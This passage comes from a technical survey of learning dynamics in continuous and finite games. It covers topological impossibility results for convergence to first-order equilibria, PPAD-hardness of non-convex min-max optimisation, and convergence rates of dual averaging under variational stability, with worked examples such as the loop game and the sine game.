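c₁ = −φ(x) − ½‖x − y‖² and c₂ = φ(x) + ½‖x − y‖²,

where φ(z) = z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − z₂. As before, player 1 wants to be far from player 2, who wants to be close. Player 1 now also wants φ(x) to be large. Player 2's cost is convex in y, so only player 1's cost is non-convex.

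The slope of player 2's cost in coordinate j is yⱼ − xⱼ, so player 2 has a downhill direction unless y = x. When y = x, the distance term adds nothing to player 1's slopes, and player 1's condition depends only on

∇φ(z) = (z₂ − z₃, z₁ + z₃ − 1, z₂ − z₁).

Player 1 wants to raise φ, so the usual sign rule for an interval is reversed. An entry of ∇φ may be negative if its coordinate is at 0 and positive if its coordinate is at 1, and it must be zero if the coordinate is strictly between 0 and 1.

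On the edge of points (t, 0, 0), with t between 0 and 1, the gradient is (0, t − 1, −t). The first coordinate is free and its entry is zero. The other two coordinates are at 0 and their entries are never positive, so the whole edge satisfies the condition. Five more edges also satisfy it, and the six form a closed loop through the corners (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,1,1), (0,1,1), (0,0,1) and back to (0,0,0). The only other solution is the centre p = (½, ½, ½), where the gradient vanishes. The first-order equilibria are therefore the profiles (z, z) with z on the loop or at the centre.

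None of these profiles is a local Nash equilibrium. If both players are at the same point of an edge, player 1 can lower its cost by moving along the edge, because φ stays at 0 while the distance from player 2 grows. At the centre, player 1 can also gain by moving, because both φ and the distance increase in some directions. The theorem below is therefore about reaching profiles that player 1 would leave if it considered more than the slopes of its cost.

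### Why a hole in the target is an obstacle

Soleymani and colleagues ask whether a learning rule can attract play uniformly if it maps each strategy profile continuously to the next and leaves every first-order equilibrium fixed. Uniform attraction means that for every neighbourhood of the equilibrium set, there is a number N such that play from every starting profile is in that neighbourhood after N rounds.

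Suppose the target is the loop alone and N rounds of the rule carry the whole six-dimensional cube of profiles into a thin tube around it. The cube has no holes, so the loop can be shrunk continuously to a point inside it. Applying the N rounds to every stage of this shrinking leaves the loop itself in place, because the rule fixes each of its points, and moves all later stages into the tube. The rule is continuous, so the result is still a continuous shrinking of the loop to a point, now entirely within the tube. This is impossible because the loop runs once around the tube's hole.

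The isolated centre creates a simpler obstacle. The cube is connected, so its image under a continuous rule is also connected. That image cannot lie within the union of two disjoint neighbourhoods and contain a fixed point in each. The same argument applies to any game with two separate first-order equilibria, including the saddle game on [−1, 1]², which has three. The loop is a stronger obstacle because it remains even if the rule need not have a fixed point near the centre.

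Uniformity matters in both arguments. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that came up in discussions with Gil Kalai and Venkat Anantharam. A point on the unit disc moves straight up at speed 1 − x² − y². Every point of the circle stays fixed, and every interior start converges to the upper half of the circle. The attraction is not uniform, because a start just inside the bottom must cross the whole disc, and this takes longer the closer it is to the bottom. The circle attracts every start but is not stable, since a tiny push inwards from the bottom sends play to the other side. Soleymani and colleagues prove that a target that is stable and attracts every start also attracts uniformly, so their theorem excludes such targets as well.

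Convergence from every start is still possible in the loop game. Suppose player 1 ignores player 2 and follows dx/dt = ∇φ(x), except that coordinates at the edge of the cube do not move out of it, while player 2 follows dy/dt = x − y. This rule is stationary exactly at the first-order equilibria. Everywhere else, V = −φ(x) + ½‖x − y‖² decreases at a rate of at least half of ‖dx/dt‖² + ‖x − y‖². V equals 0 on the loop and ¼ at the centre.

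The centre prevents stability here. Near it, φ = −¼ + ½r² − 3s², where r is the distance from the diagonal joining (0,1,0) and (1,0,1), the two corners missing from the loop, and s measures position along that diagonal. Starting points on the diagonal go to the centre, while r grows like eᵗ for all others. Reaching r = 0.5 takes about 6 units of time from r = 0.001 and about 13 from r = 0.000001, so no single time is long enough for every starting point.

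The theorem implies that no continuous function V can be zero exactly on the set of first-order equilibria and decrease in every round that starts outside it. A proof that play reaches equilibrium from every starting point therefore cannot use the common method of showing that the distance to the whole set shrinks in every round.

### Which methods the barrier covers

The theorem allows a different map in every round, so changing the step size does not avoid the impossibility. It covers projected gradient play (which moves back into the action set after each step), its continuous-time version and the extra-gradient method. It also covers methods with memory, such as momentum and optimistic methods, which reuse earlier gradients. For these, the state is the profile together with the memory. The argument still works if the memory takes values in a compact set without holes and the target pairs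 each equilibrium with the same memory state, such as zero momentum.

The theorem does not cover random or discontinuous rules, or rules that aim at one selected equilibrium. For example, moving straight towards the centre from every start is continuous and attracts uniformly, but it moves play away from every equilibrium on the loop. A rule may also keep moving along the equilibrium set without settling.

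Gradient play comes close to this last behaviour when play is slightly off the loop. Suppose both players are on the edge (t, 0, 0), but player 1's first coordinate is 0.51 and player 2's is 0.50. In continuous time, both coordinates rise at speed x₁ − y₁ = 0.01, so the gap stays the same until player 1 reaches the corner after 49 units of time. Player 2 then closes the gap. An error of 0.01 has moved the resting point by half the length of the edge, although play was never far from the set of equilibria.

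### Approximate targets and nearby games

Soleymani and colleagues measure how far a profile is from first-order equilibrium by how far a projected gradient step of size η would move each player, taking the larger of the two distances. A profile is an ε-approximate first-order equilibrium if this distance is at most ε. For every ε below some positive threshold m, the approximate equilibria still include the loop, and all of them lie close to the loop or the centre, so the barrier also applies to approximate equilibria.

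The barrier also survives small changes to the game. If the own-gradients of another game differ from those of the loop game by at most δ everywhere, and ηδ < m/4, the barrier holds for every ε with ηδ ≤ ε < m − ηδ. The quadratic zero-sum games with this barrier fill a region of positive volume, so it does not depend on an exact coincidence among the coefficients. Two is the lowest payoff degree that can produce the barrier, because if a zero-sum payoff is linear, the first-order equilibria on a box are a product of faces, which has no holes.

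The condition in these robust versions is stronger than in the exact one, because the rule must not move at any approximate equilibrium. Gradient play does not meet it, since it keeps moving there by up to ε per step. Because of the lower limit on ε, the theorem also does not apply to the exact equilibria of a perturbed game, which may no longer form a loop.

### The same obstacle in a finite game

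Milionis and colleagues had earlier found a loop among the mixed Nash equilibria of a 3 × 3 game due to Kohlberg and Mertens. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column. Each cell lists player 1's cost, then player 2's.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1, −1 | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 2 |

The six cells other than top-centre, middle-left and bottom-right are Nash equilibria. Each shares its row with one other equilibrium and its column with another. In each such pair, the player whose action differs between the two equilibria is indifferent, so every mixture of the two is also an equilibrium. These mixtures join the six cells into a closed hexagon, which is the entire set of Nash equilibria.

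Milionis and colleagues consider continuous, deterministic rules that stay put at every Nash equilibrium. They call such a rule Nash convergent if some continuous function V decreases along play everywhere else and is constant on each connected piece of the equilibrium set. They prove that no rule, in continuous or discrete time, meets these conditions in this game. V has a single value on the hexagon, so the regions where V is only slightly higher are thin rings. These rings would have to attract the whole space, which the rubber-band argument rules out.

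This definition is less strict than uniform attraction, because V may take different values on separate pieces. The climbing rule for the loop game satisfies it, with V equal to 0 on the loop and ¼ at the centre. The theorem for the 3 × 3 game is harder to get around, because the hexagon is the only piece and so this extra freedom does not help.

The 3 × 3 example is limited because it depends on ties between costs. Almost all finite games are nondegenerate, which means roughly that they have no such ties. Nondegenerate games have a finite, odd number of separate equilibria, and Milionis and colleagues give a simple Nash-convergent rule for them. The rule fixes one equilibrium and moves every profile straight towards it, at a speed proportional to the total gain players could make by deviating. The speed is zero at every equilibrium, and the squared distance to the chosen equilibrium serves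 as V.

The impossibility extends to a set of games with positive volume when the target is the set of approximate equilibria and every one of them must be a rest point of the rule. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (*Nash, Conley, and Computation*, 2022) find numerically that this holds for tolerances up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

### Players who use only their own costs

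In an uncoupled rule, such as gradient play, each player's update depends only on the current profile and that player's own cost function. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study rules of the form dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(x; cᵢ), where each fᵢ has continuous derivatives, in families of games that each have exactly one Nash equilibrium. They require play to converge from every start in every game of the family. They also require all eigenvalues of the derivative matrix of f at the equilibrium to have negative real parts, which makes the equilibrium locally attracting. They prove that, near certain games, no uncoupled rule meets these requirements.

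Without the restriction on information, the task would be trivial, because the rule dx/dt = x* − x converges to the equilibrium x* from any starting point. But x* depends on every player's costs, so no player can compute its own component of x* from its own cost function alone.

The core of the proof is easiest to see when each player chooses one number. Suppose that near the equilibrium at the origin, player 1's best response to y is s₁y and player 2's best response to x is s₂x. Consider the profile (s₁y, y), where player 1 is playing its best response. The family contains another game in which player 1 has the same cost function, but y is player 2's best choice whatever player 1 does. Its unique equilibrium is (s₁y, y), so the rule must stay there. Player 1 sees the same profile and has the same cost function in both games, so it must also stay there in the original game. Hence f₁(s₁y,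 y) = 0 for every y near 0.

Let −a be the derivative of f₁ in x at the origin. Attraction in the second game requires a > 0. Differentiating f₁(s₁y, y) = 0 shows that the derivative of f₁ in y is as₁. The same reasoning for player 2 gives derivatives −b in y and bs₂ in x, with b > 0. The matrix of derivatives has rows (−a, as₁) and (bs₂, −b), and its determinant is ab(1 − s₁s₂). If s₁s₂ > 1, the determinant is negative for every positive a and b, so one eigenvalue is positive and the equilibrium is unstable.

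In the saddle game, where c₁ = x²/2 + xy and c₂ = y²/2 + 4xy, the best responses have slopes −1 and −4, whose product is 4. So gradient play fails there, as does every smooth uncoupled rule of this form that succeeds in the auxiliary games of the proof.

Hart and Mas-Colell want bounded action sets, but this construction would not work on an interval. Continuous best responses that have s₁s₂ > 1 at the origin and cannot leave the interval must produce another equilibrium further out. Their players therefore choose points in the unit disc. Player i's cost is ‖xᵢ − g(xⱼ)‖², where g doubles points near the centre and rotates points on the rim by 45 degrees. The rotation prevents other equilibria, and the doubling again gives a product of 4. The four-by-four version of the matrix then always has an eigenvalue with positive real part. Each cost is convex in the player's own action, so uncoupled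 rules would still fail if convexity were assumed.

Their other example, which goes back to James Jordan, has three players with two strategies each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. At the only equilibrium, everyone plays each strategy with probability ½. A small change in player 3's payoffs can move player 1's equilibrium probability to any q near ½ while the other players' probabilities stay at ½. Player 1's rule does not depend on player 3's payoffs, so it must keep player 1's probability fixed at every profile (q, ½, ½) with q near ½. The derivative of this rule with respect to player 1's own probability is therefore zero at the equilibrium, and the same holds for the other players. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian then sum to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

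The theorem does not rule out uncoupled rules that work in special families of games, such as zero-sum games, where a player's own cost function determines its opponent's. It also allows for rules that use memory and randomness. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and recall the last two periods can reach pure Nash equilibria where these exist.

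### Rules whose steps are hard to compute

The straight-line rule for nondegenerate finite games requires a known equilibrium before its first step. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of finding one using PPAD, a class of problems defined by a problem called End-of-the-Line. This problem concerns a network whose nodes are all strings of N bits. Two short programs compute each node's successor and predecessor, so the nodes lie on paths and closed cycles. The all-zeros node starts a path, and the task is to find any other node where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because a path in a finite network cannot go on forever. But with 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ nodes, and following the path could mean visiting a large share of them.

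PPAD contains every problem that can be translated into End-of-the-Line in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input size. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD can be translated into it in polynomial time, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player finite game is PPAD-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would give one for every problem in PPAD. This would mean that P = PPAD, which researchers consider unlikely but have not disproved.

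Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, call a convergent rule locally tractable if players can compute each step efficiently, even if the rule needs exponentially many steps. The straight-line rule is not locally tractable unless P = PPAD. One step gives the direction of a line that contains the chosen equilibrium. Along that line, a profile depends on one number, and in a two-player game the equilibrium conditions become quadratic inequalities in that number. These inequalities take little time to solve, so an efficient way to compute one step would give an efficient way to find an equilibrium.

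Their other family of convergent rules divides the space of profiles into slices that each contain an equilibrium, and steers play within each slice. If the steps of these rules could be computed efficiently, a randomized algorithm could quickly decide whether a game has only one equilibrium. That problem is NP-hard, so every problem in NP would then have a fast randomized algorithm, which is another consequence that researchers do not expect.

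Biggar and colleagues also prove a more general result about rules with a function V that certifies convergence. If V and the rule's steps could both be computed efficiently in every game, finding a Nash equilibrium would be a local-search problem, in which each step improves a score. PPAD would then equal its subclass CLS, the PPAD problems that this kind of local search can also solve.

Without an efficiently computable V, the question is open. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if some locally tractable rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. They also show why the usual strategy, querying the supposed rule and extracting an equilibrium from its answers, is unlikely to prove the conjecture. An adversary can answer every query with an exponentially small step of a well-known rule. The questioner could have computed these steps alone and so learns nothing new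 from them, and some convergent rule is always consistent with the answers.

### First-order equilibria that are hard to find

Finding even a first-order equilibrium of a non-convex game can be computationally hard, which limits every learning rule, coupled or uncoupled. If a rule reached an approximate first-order equilibrium of every game in polynomially many rounds, with little computation per round, a computer could solve the problem efficiently by simulating the rule.

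The hardness results concern zero-sum games in which one player minimises a smooth function f(x, y) and the other maximises it, where f is neither convex in x nor concave in y. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, showed that finding a first-order equilibrium is in PPAD, and that it is PPAD-hard under coupled constraints, where one player's choice limits what the other may choose. Such constraints can force x and y to stay close together. If f(x, y) = G(x)·(x − y) and x is nearly equal to y, the gradients are close to G(x) and −G(x), and the first-order equilibria solve a fixed-point problem that G encodes. A suitable G makes that problem as hard as any in PPAD. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) obtains hardness even when f is concave in y, which means that much of the hardness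 comes from the coupled constraints.

In an ordinary game, each player chooses from its own set, and no constraint links their choices. Earlier hardness proofs for Nash equilibria made one player imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game the imitated player then has an incentive to move away, as in the chase game. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) avoids this obstacle and proves that the min-max problem is PPAD-hard even when each player chooses from the cube [0, 1]ᵈ.

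The construction turns a circuit of logic gates into a game. Each wire of the circuit gets a block of variables for each player, and the wire carries a 1 if the two blocks are far apart and a 0 if they are close. Downstream gates interfere with the slopes at each wire, so the construction makes n copies of the variables and adds to each copy a different correction from an evenly spaced grid. The interference grows only like log n, while the grid widens in proportion to n, so for large n the corrections in some copies nearly cancel the interference. At any first-order equilibrium, either every wire then carries the correct value, which solves the circuit problem, or some wire's blocks stay close when they should be far apart. In the second case, the players' variables nearly coincide in one copy and solve a fixed-point problem built into the gate. Both problems are PPAD-hard.

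The theorem holds even for moderate accuracy, with 1/ε bounded by a power of the number of variables d. So no algorithm can solve the problem in time polynomial in d and 1/ε unless P = PPAD. By contrast, descent on a single smooth function reaches an approximate stationary point in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, even without convexity.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, prove hardness even when f is quadratic, contains no squared variables, and has each variable in at most three terms. In the same month, *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) gave a related proof that starts from polynomials of degree three. Bernasconi and colleagues note that the problem is tractable when f is linear, or convex in x and concave in y. It is also solvable in time polynomial in d and 1/ε when f is non-convex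 in x but concave in y. The six-edge loop game falls in this last class, because player 2's cost is convex. No continuous rule can make its first-order equilibria a stable target, but algorithms can find one quickly, even in versions that combine many copies of the loop.

These results all depend on P ≠ PPAD. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) needs no such assumption, because it counts how often an algorithm must evaluate f or its gradient. On the cube, the number of evaluations grows exponentially with d, even when ε shrinks only like an inverse power of d. A learning rule that uses only costs and gradients therefore needs exponentially many observations in the worst case, however much computing power the players have.

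When each player chooses a single number, a fine enough grid always contains an ε-approximate first-order equilibrium, and searching it takes on the order of 1/ε² evaluations. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves that every deterministic method needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries on the unit square, so this minimum grows tenfold with every two additional decimal places of accuracy. It also shows that the problem is CLS-hard, so a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy would make every problem in CLS solvable in polynomial time.

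## Noisy gradients in games whose equilibrium attracts play

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not rule out uncoupled rules that work in a restricted class of games. One such class is games with a variationally stable equilibrium, where any small enough step against the players' gradients brings the profile closer to the equilibrium. *Learning in Games with Continuous Action Sets and Unknown Payoff Functions* (Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2016) introduced variational stability and proved that players who see only noisy gradients reach such an equilibrium. Its two main theorems do not require convex costs.

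### Dual averaging

Their algorithm, dual averaging, comes from Nesterov's work on convex optimisation. Each player i keeps a running total Yᵢ, with one entry per coordinate of its action. In every round t, each player

1. plays xᵢ = Qᵢ(Yᵢ), where Qᵢ turns totals into feasible actions;
2. receives gᵢ, a noisy measurement of the gradient of its own cost at the profile just played;
3. replaces Yᵢ with Yᵢ − γₜgᵢ, where γₜ is the step size.

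The map Qᵢ picks the action z that maximises Yᵢ·z − hᵢ(z). The regulariser hᵢ is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Without hᵢ, the player would maximise a linear function and would generally play an extreme action. Play could then never settle at an interior equilibrium, and a small error in the totals could make it jump from one extreme to another.

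With hᵢ(z) = ½‖z‖², the player plays the feasible action nearest to its total. If every action is feasible, the action equals the total and the algorithm is ordinary gradient play. If the action is a probability distribution over a finite list, the regulariser Σ zₖ log zₖ makes each probability proportional to exp(Yₖ). For a list of two items, totals of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%.

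Dual averaging belongs to a wider family called mirror descent, in which players step in the space of gradients and map the result back to actions. Projected gradient play is also in this family, but it starts each step from the current action instead of the running total of gradient steps. This matters at the boundary of the action set. Suppose a player on [0, 1] has its best action at 0, where its cost has slope 0.5, and measures the slope with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Under projected gradient play, about 31% of the measurements taken at 0 are negative, and each of them moves the player off 0. Under dual averaging, the true slope keeps lowering the total while the noise averages out, so after finitely many rounds the total stays below zero and the player plays exactly 0 from then on. Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove this for every "sharp" equilibrium, where any feasible move raises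 the mover's cost to first order, provided Q can output boundary actions. The result holds almost surely if the equilibrium is globally stable, and otherwise with high probability when play starts nearby.

### Variational stability without convexity

Monotonicity compares every pair of profiles, while variational stability compares each profile x only with the equilibrium x*. In a monotone game F(x)·(x − x*) ≥ F(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0, where the last inequality is the first-order condition at x*. Variational stability also requires that F(x)·(x − x*) be zero only at equilibria. The game with costs xy and −xy is monotone but not variationally stable, because this product is xy − xy = 0 everywhere. Gradient play in this game spirals outwards at any step size, and Gadjov and Pavel (2021), in *On the exact convergence to Nash equilibrium in hypomonotone regimes*, note that even in continuous time it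 circles the origin forever.

A globally stable x* is a Nash equilibrium even if the costs are not convex. If the other players stay at x* and player i moves in a straight line from xᵢ* to another action z, then at a fraction s of the way the slope of player i's cost is F(x)·(x − x*)/s, where x is the profile at that point. Stability makes this slope nonnegative, so the cost never falls along the line and z is no better than xᵢ*. The cost may be concave along the line, as long as it does not decrease. If the stability inequality holds only near x*, the argument covers only nearby actions, and x* is a local Nash equilibrium.

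Global stability also rules out separate equilibria. Any first-order equilibrium x′ satisfies F(x′)·(x* − x′) ≥ 0. Stability gives F(x′)·(x′ − x*) ≥ 0, so both products are zero. For a single stable point x*, Mertikopoulos and Zhou's definition allows the product to be zero only at x*, so x′ = x*. They also define stability for a set of equilibria and prove that such a set must be convex. The loop of equilibria in Soleymani and colleagues' game is not convex, so it cannot be variationally stable.

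Even a cost that is concave everywhere can satisfy the condition. In an example from Mertikopoulos and Zhou, converted to costs, a single player picks d numbers between 0 and 1 and minimises the sum of √(1 + xₖ). Every partial derivative is positive, so the inner product of the gradient with x is positive everywhere except at the minimum, x = 0.

### The sine game

Two players who pick x and y in [−4, 4] show what the condition allows in a genuine game. Their costs are

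c₁ = x² + 3 sin²x + xy and c₂ = y² + 3 sin²y − xy.

Player 1's cost has curvature 2 + 6 cos 2x in x, which is negative between about 0.96 and 2.19 and equals −4 at x = π/2. The costs are therefore not convex, and the game is not monotone. As in the chase game, the players respond to each other with opposite signs, so the game has no weighted potential either.

The own-gradient field is F = (2x + 3 sin 2x + y, 2y + 3 sin 2y − x). Its product with (x, y) is

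x(2x + 3 sin 2x) + y(2y + 3 sin 2y),

because the coupling terms cancel. For x between 0 and π/2, both parts of 2x + 3 sin 2x are positive, and for larger x the sum never falls below 1.5. Negative x gives the same values with the sign reversed, so the product is positive everywhere except at the origin. It is in fact at least 0.69(x² + y²). The origin is therefore globally stable and is the only Nash equilibrium.

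A player's cost can still have several local minima while the other player is away from equilibrium. If player 2 stays at −3, player 1's cost has a minimum of −0.59 at x = 0.41 and a worse local minimum of −0.26 at x = 2.69. Player 1 would stop at the worse one if it started at 3 and moved downhill in small steps. When player 2 also moves, the slope of its cost in y at (2.69, −3) is about −7.8, so it moves up towards 0, and the worse minimum disappears once y passes about −1.5.

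The opposite signs of the coupling terms are essential here. If player 2's cost contained +xy instead of −xy, the game would have a potential, but gradient play starting near (2.61, −2.61) would converge to that point. Player 1's cost there is 0.76, and switching to x = 0.35 would lower it to −0.44, so the point is only a local Nash equilibrium.

### How one round changes the distance to equilibrium

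Take dual averaging with the regulariser ½‖z‖², and let xₜ be the feasible profile nearest to the total Yₜ. Measure progress by

Vₜ = ‖Yₜ − x*‖² − ‖Yₜ − xₜ‖².

When the total is feasible, Yₜ = xₜ and Vₜ is the squared distance from xₜ to the equilibrium x*. Otherwise Vₜ is at least that squared distance, because the lines from xₜ to Yₜ and from xₜ to x* meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Play therefore converges to x* if Vₜ tends to zero.

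After the update Yₜ₊₁ = Yₜ − γₜgₜ, expanding the square gives

‖Yₜ₊₁ − x*‖² = ‖Yₜ − x*‖² − 2γₜgₜ·(Yₜ − x*) + γₜ²‖gₜ‖².

The other part of Vₜ is the squared distance from the total to the set of feasible profiles. This is a convex function of the total with gradient 2(Yₜ − xₜ), so it lies above its tangent:

‖Yₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁‖² ≥ ‖Yₜ − xₜ‖² − 2γₜgₜ·(Yₜ − xₜ).

Subtracting this from the equation above leaves

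Vₜ₊₁ ≤ Vₜ − 2γₜgₜ·(xₜ − x*) + γₜ²‖gₜ‖².

The argument needs convex action sets but places no condition on the shape of the costs. For other regularisers, Mertikopoulos and Zhou replace Vₜ with the Fenchel coupling, h(x*) + h*(Y) − Y·x*, where h*(Y) is the largest value of Y·z − h(z). The coupling is half of Vₜ in the Euclidean case and satisfies a similar inequality in general.

In the sine game without noise, suppose play is at (3, −3) and the step size is 0.1. The slopes are 2.16 and −8.16, so the next profile is (2.78, −2.18), and the squared distance to the origin falls from 18 to 12.5.

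### Noise, bias and the choice of steps

Now split the signal into gradient, measurement noise and bias, gₜ = F(xₜ) + Uₜ + bₜ. As with ordinary gradient steps, noise raises Vₜ on average only through the squared step, while bias counts in proportion to the step itself. To see what this adds up to over a whole run, let σ² bound the noise variance and R the distance from x* to any feasible profile. The sum of the noise terms −2γₜUₜ·(xₜ − x*) then has variance at most 4R²σ²Σγₜ², and the squared-signal terms add up to at most a constant times Σγₜ² on average. Bias can point the same way every time, so it can add as much as 2RΣγₜ‖bₜ‖. Together, these bounds suggest three conditions:

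Σγₜ = ∞, Σγₜ² < ∞ and Σγₜ‖bₜ‖ < ∞.

Steps of 1/t^0.6 satisfy both conditions on the steps. They work with a bias that shrinks like 1/t^0.5, because the products of step and bias shrink like 1/t^1.1 and have a finite sum.

Under the three conditions, the Robbins–Siegmund lemma shows that Vₜ converges and that the sum of γₜF(xₜ)·(xₜ − x*) is finite. Since the step sizes γₜ have an infinite sum, F(xₜ)·(xₜ − x*) must tend to zero along a subsequence. If x* is the only profile where this product is zero, xₜ tends to x* along that subsequence. When the action sets are intervals, Vₜ equals the squared distance from xₜ to x* whenever the two are close enough, so Vₜ tends to zero along the subsequence too. Since Vₜ converges, its limit is zero, and play converges to x*.

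Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove a more general global theorem for unbiased measurements with bounded variance. They assume that the own-gradient field is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at most in proportion to the change in the profile, and that the Fenchel coupling tends to zero whenever play approaches the equilibrium. If the game's set of Nash equilibria is globally stable and the steps satisfy the two conditions above, play converges to that set with probability one from any starting point. Their proof compares the totals with the continuous-time path dY/dt = −F(Q(Y)), which the totals follow increasingly closely as the steps shrink.

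Step sizes of 1/t^β satisfy the theorem's conditions when 1/2 < β ≤ 1. Without noise, 0 < β ≤ 1 is enough. The threshold of 1/2 comes from assuming only that the noise has finite variance. Mertikopoulos and Zhou note that if the noise has a finite moment of order q > 2, a finer argument allows any β above 2/(q + 2), up to 1. Normally distributed noise has finite moments of every order, so it permits essentially the same step sizes as no noise.

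If the inequality holds only near x*, convergence is guaranteed only with high probability. For every δ > 0, if the steps are small enough and play starts close enough to a stable set, play converges to that set with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof bounds the two sources of error separately. Suppose the inequality holds wherever the Fenchel coupling is below 3ε, and play starts where the coupling is below ε. The coupling stays below 3ε if the accumulated noise terms and the accumulated squared-signal terms each remain below ε. Each of these bounds holds with probability at least 1 − δ/2 if Σγₜ² is at most δε²/(2σ²D²) and at most δε/G², where D is the diameter of the set of profiles and G² bounds the mean squared signal.

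These limits can be restrictive. With D = 2, σ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, play starts within 0.45 of the equilibrium, and the inequality must hold up to a distance of about 0.77. Unless G² exceeds 80, the binding limit is Σγₜ² ≤ 0.0000625. The sum of the steps measures how far play has advanced along the continuous-time path. Steps of a/t require a ≤ 0.0062, and their sum reaches 1 only after about 10⁷⁰ rounds. Steps of a/t^0.6 require a ≤ 0.0033, but their sum reaches 1 after about 160,000 rounds. Steps proportional to 1/t can therefore satisfy the limits and still be too slow to be useful. The bound is conservative, and larger steps may well succeed.

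### Where the original analysis uses convex costs

The proofs of the global and local theorems use only the stability inequality, but Mertikopoulos and Zhou need convexity in several other places:

- **Limits of play.** They show that if play converges with positive probability, its limit is a Nash equilibrium, even in games without variational stability. Without convex costs, the same proof shows only that the limit is a first-order equilibrium.
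- **Local stability.** With convex costs, a locally stable set consists of Nash equilibria. Without convexity, its members are only local Nash equilibria, so the local theorem may lead play to a profile that a player would leave by making a large move.
- **Averages in zero-sum games.** With convex costs, the running average of the actions converges to the set of Nash equilibria even if play itself circles. The proof uses convexity to bound the gain from a deviation by a slope, and again to replace the average cost with the cost of the average action. Neither step is valid for non-convex costs.

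### How fast play converges

Adding up the one-round inequality over n unbiased rounds gives a first rate. The expected average of F(xₜ)·(xₜ − x*), weighted by the step sizes, is at most

(V₁ + G²Σγₜ²) / (2Σγₜ).

If the players know n in advance and use a constant step proportional to 1/√n, this average shrinks like 1/√n, so a hundredfold increase in rounds reduces it tenfold. The bound holds without convex costs because it averages the gaps of the profiles played, not the profiles themselves. It does not limit how far the last profile is from equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and Zhou point out that a single large error can move play far away at any time, which makes an almost sure rate for the last profile hard to obtain.

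More precise results need a stronger condition. An equilibrium is strongly variationally stable if F(x)·(x − x*) ≥ ν‖x − x*‖² for some ν > 0. The sine game satisfies this with ν = 0.69. Mertikopoulos and Zhou show that under strong stability, the average distance to equilibrium shrinks like n^(−1/4). They also show that the total distance play travels before first coming within ε of the equilibrium is, on average, at most a constant times 1/ε².

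Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Convergence Rate of Learning a Strongly Variationally Stable Equilibrium*, bound the expected squared distance to the equilibrium in the latest round when players observe only their own costs. Each player keeps a base action and plays a random action drawn from a normal distribution centered on it, with standard deviation s. In the one-point version, the player estimates the slope of its cost by multiplying the observed cost by the random displacement from its base action and dividing by s². In the two-point version, the player first subtracts from the observed cost the cost it observes when everyone plays their base actions.

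With N players and d variables each, the expected squared distance after t rounds is of order Nd/√t for the one-point version and N²d²/t for the two-point version, so halving the distance takes about 16 times as many rounds with one point and 4 times as many with two.

The difference comes from the variance of the estimates. Randomizing around the base action creates a bias of order s², because the linear errors on either side of it cancel. The variance of the one-point estimate grows like 1/s². With steps proportional to 1/t, each round adds an error of order 1/(t²s²) from the variance and s²/t from the bias to the squared distance. These errors are of the same order when s is proportional to t^(−1/4), which gives the 1/√t rate. The variance of the two-point estimate stays bounded however small s is, so s can shrink fast enough to make the bias negligible. This requires exact cost observations,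 because independent noise in the two costs would again produce a variance of order 1/s².

Both rates assume step sizes of c/t with c ≥ 1/ν, so the players must know a lower bound on ν. In the sine game, c would have to be at least about 1.44. The random actions can fall outside the action sets, and Tatarenko and Kamgarpour note that keeping them inside requires an adjustment to the updates. As functions of t, the rates match the best rates they cite for strongly monotone games.

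The theorem assumes convex costs, but the main inequality in the proof comes from strong stability and smoothness. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour list equilibria of non-convex games as future work. Their test case has three players with costs a₁a₂a₃ + aᵢ² and actions in [−1, 2]. Each cost is convex in the player's own action, but the game is not monotone. The origin is strongly stable with ν = ½, and both versions converged to it in simulation, the two-point version much faster.

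### One analysis for many algorithms

The one-round inequality holds however the signal gₜ is generated. Mertikopoulos and colleagues use this to treat many algorithms as dual averaging with different signals. For the extra-gradient method, the difference between the gradients at the trial point and at the current profile counts as bias. This bias shrinks with the step size because the trial point is one step away.

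The table lists, up to constant factors, the bias and the size of the signal for steps proportional to 1/t^β. In the payoff-based rows, players observe only costs.

| Method | Signal | Bias | Size of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | slope at the current profile | 0 | bounded |
| Extra-gradient and optimistic methods | slope at a trial profile | 1/t^β | bounded |
| One-point payoff-based learning, probes of size 1/t^p | one cost, divided by the probe size | 1/t^p | t^p |
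| Dampened gradient approximation, β = 1 | difference of two costs | 1/t | bounded |

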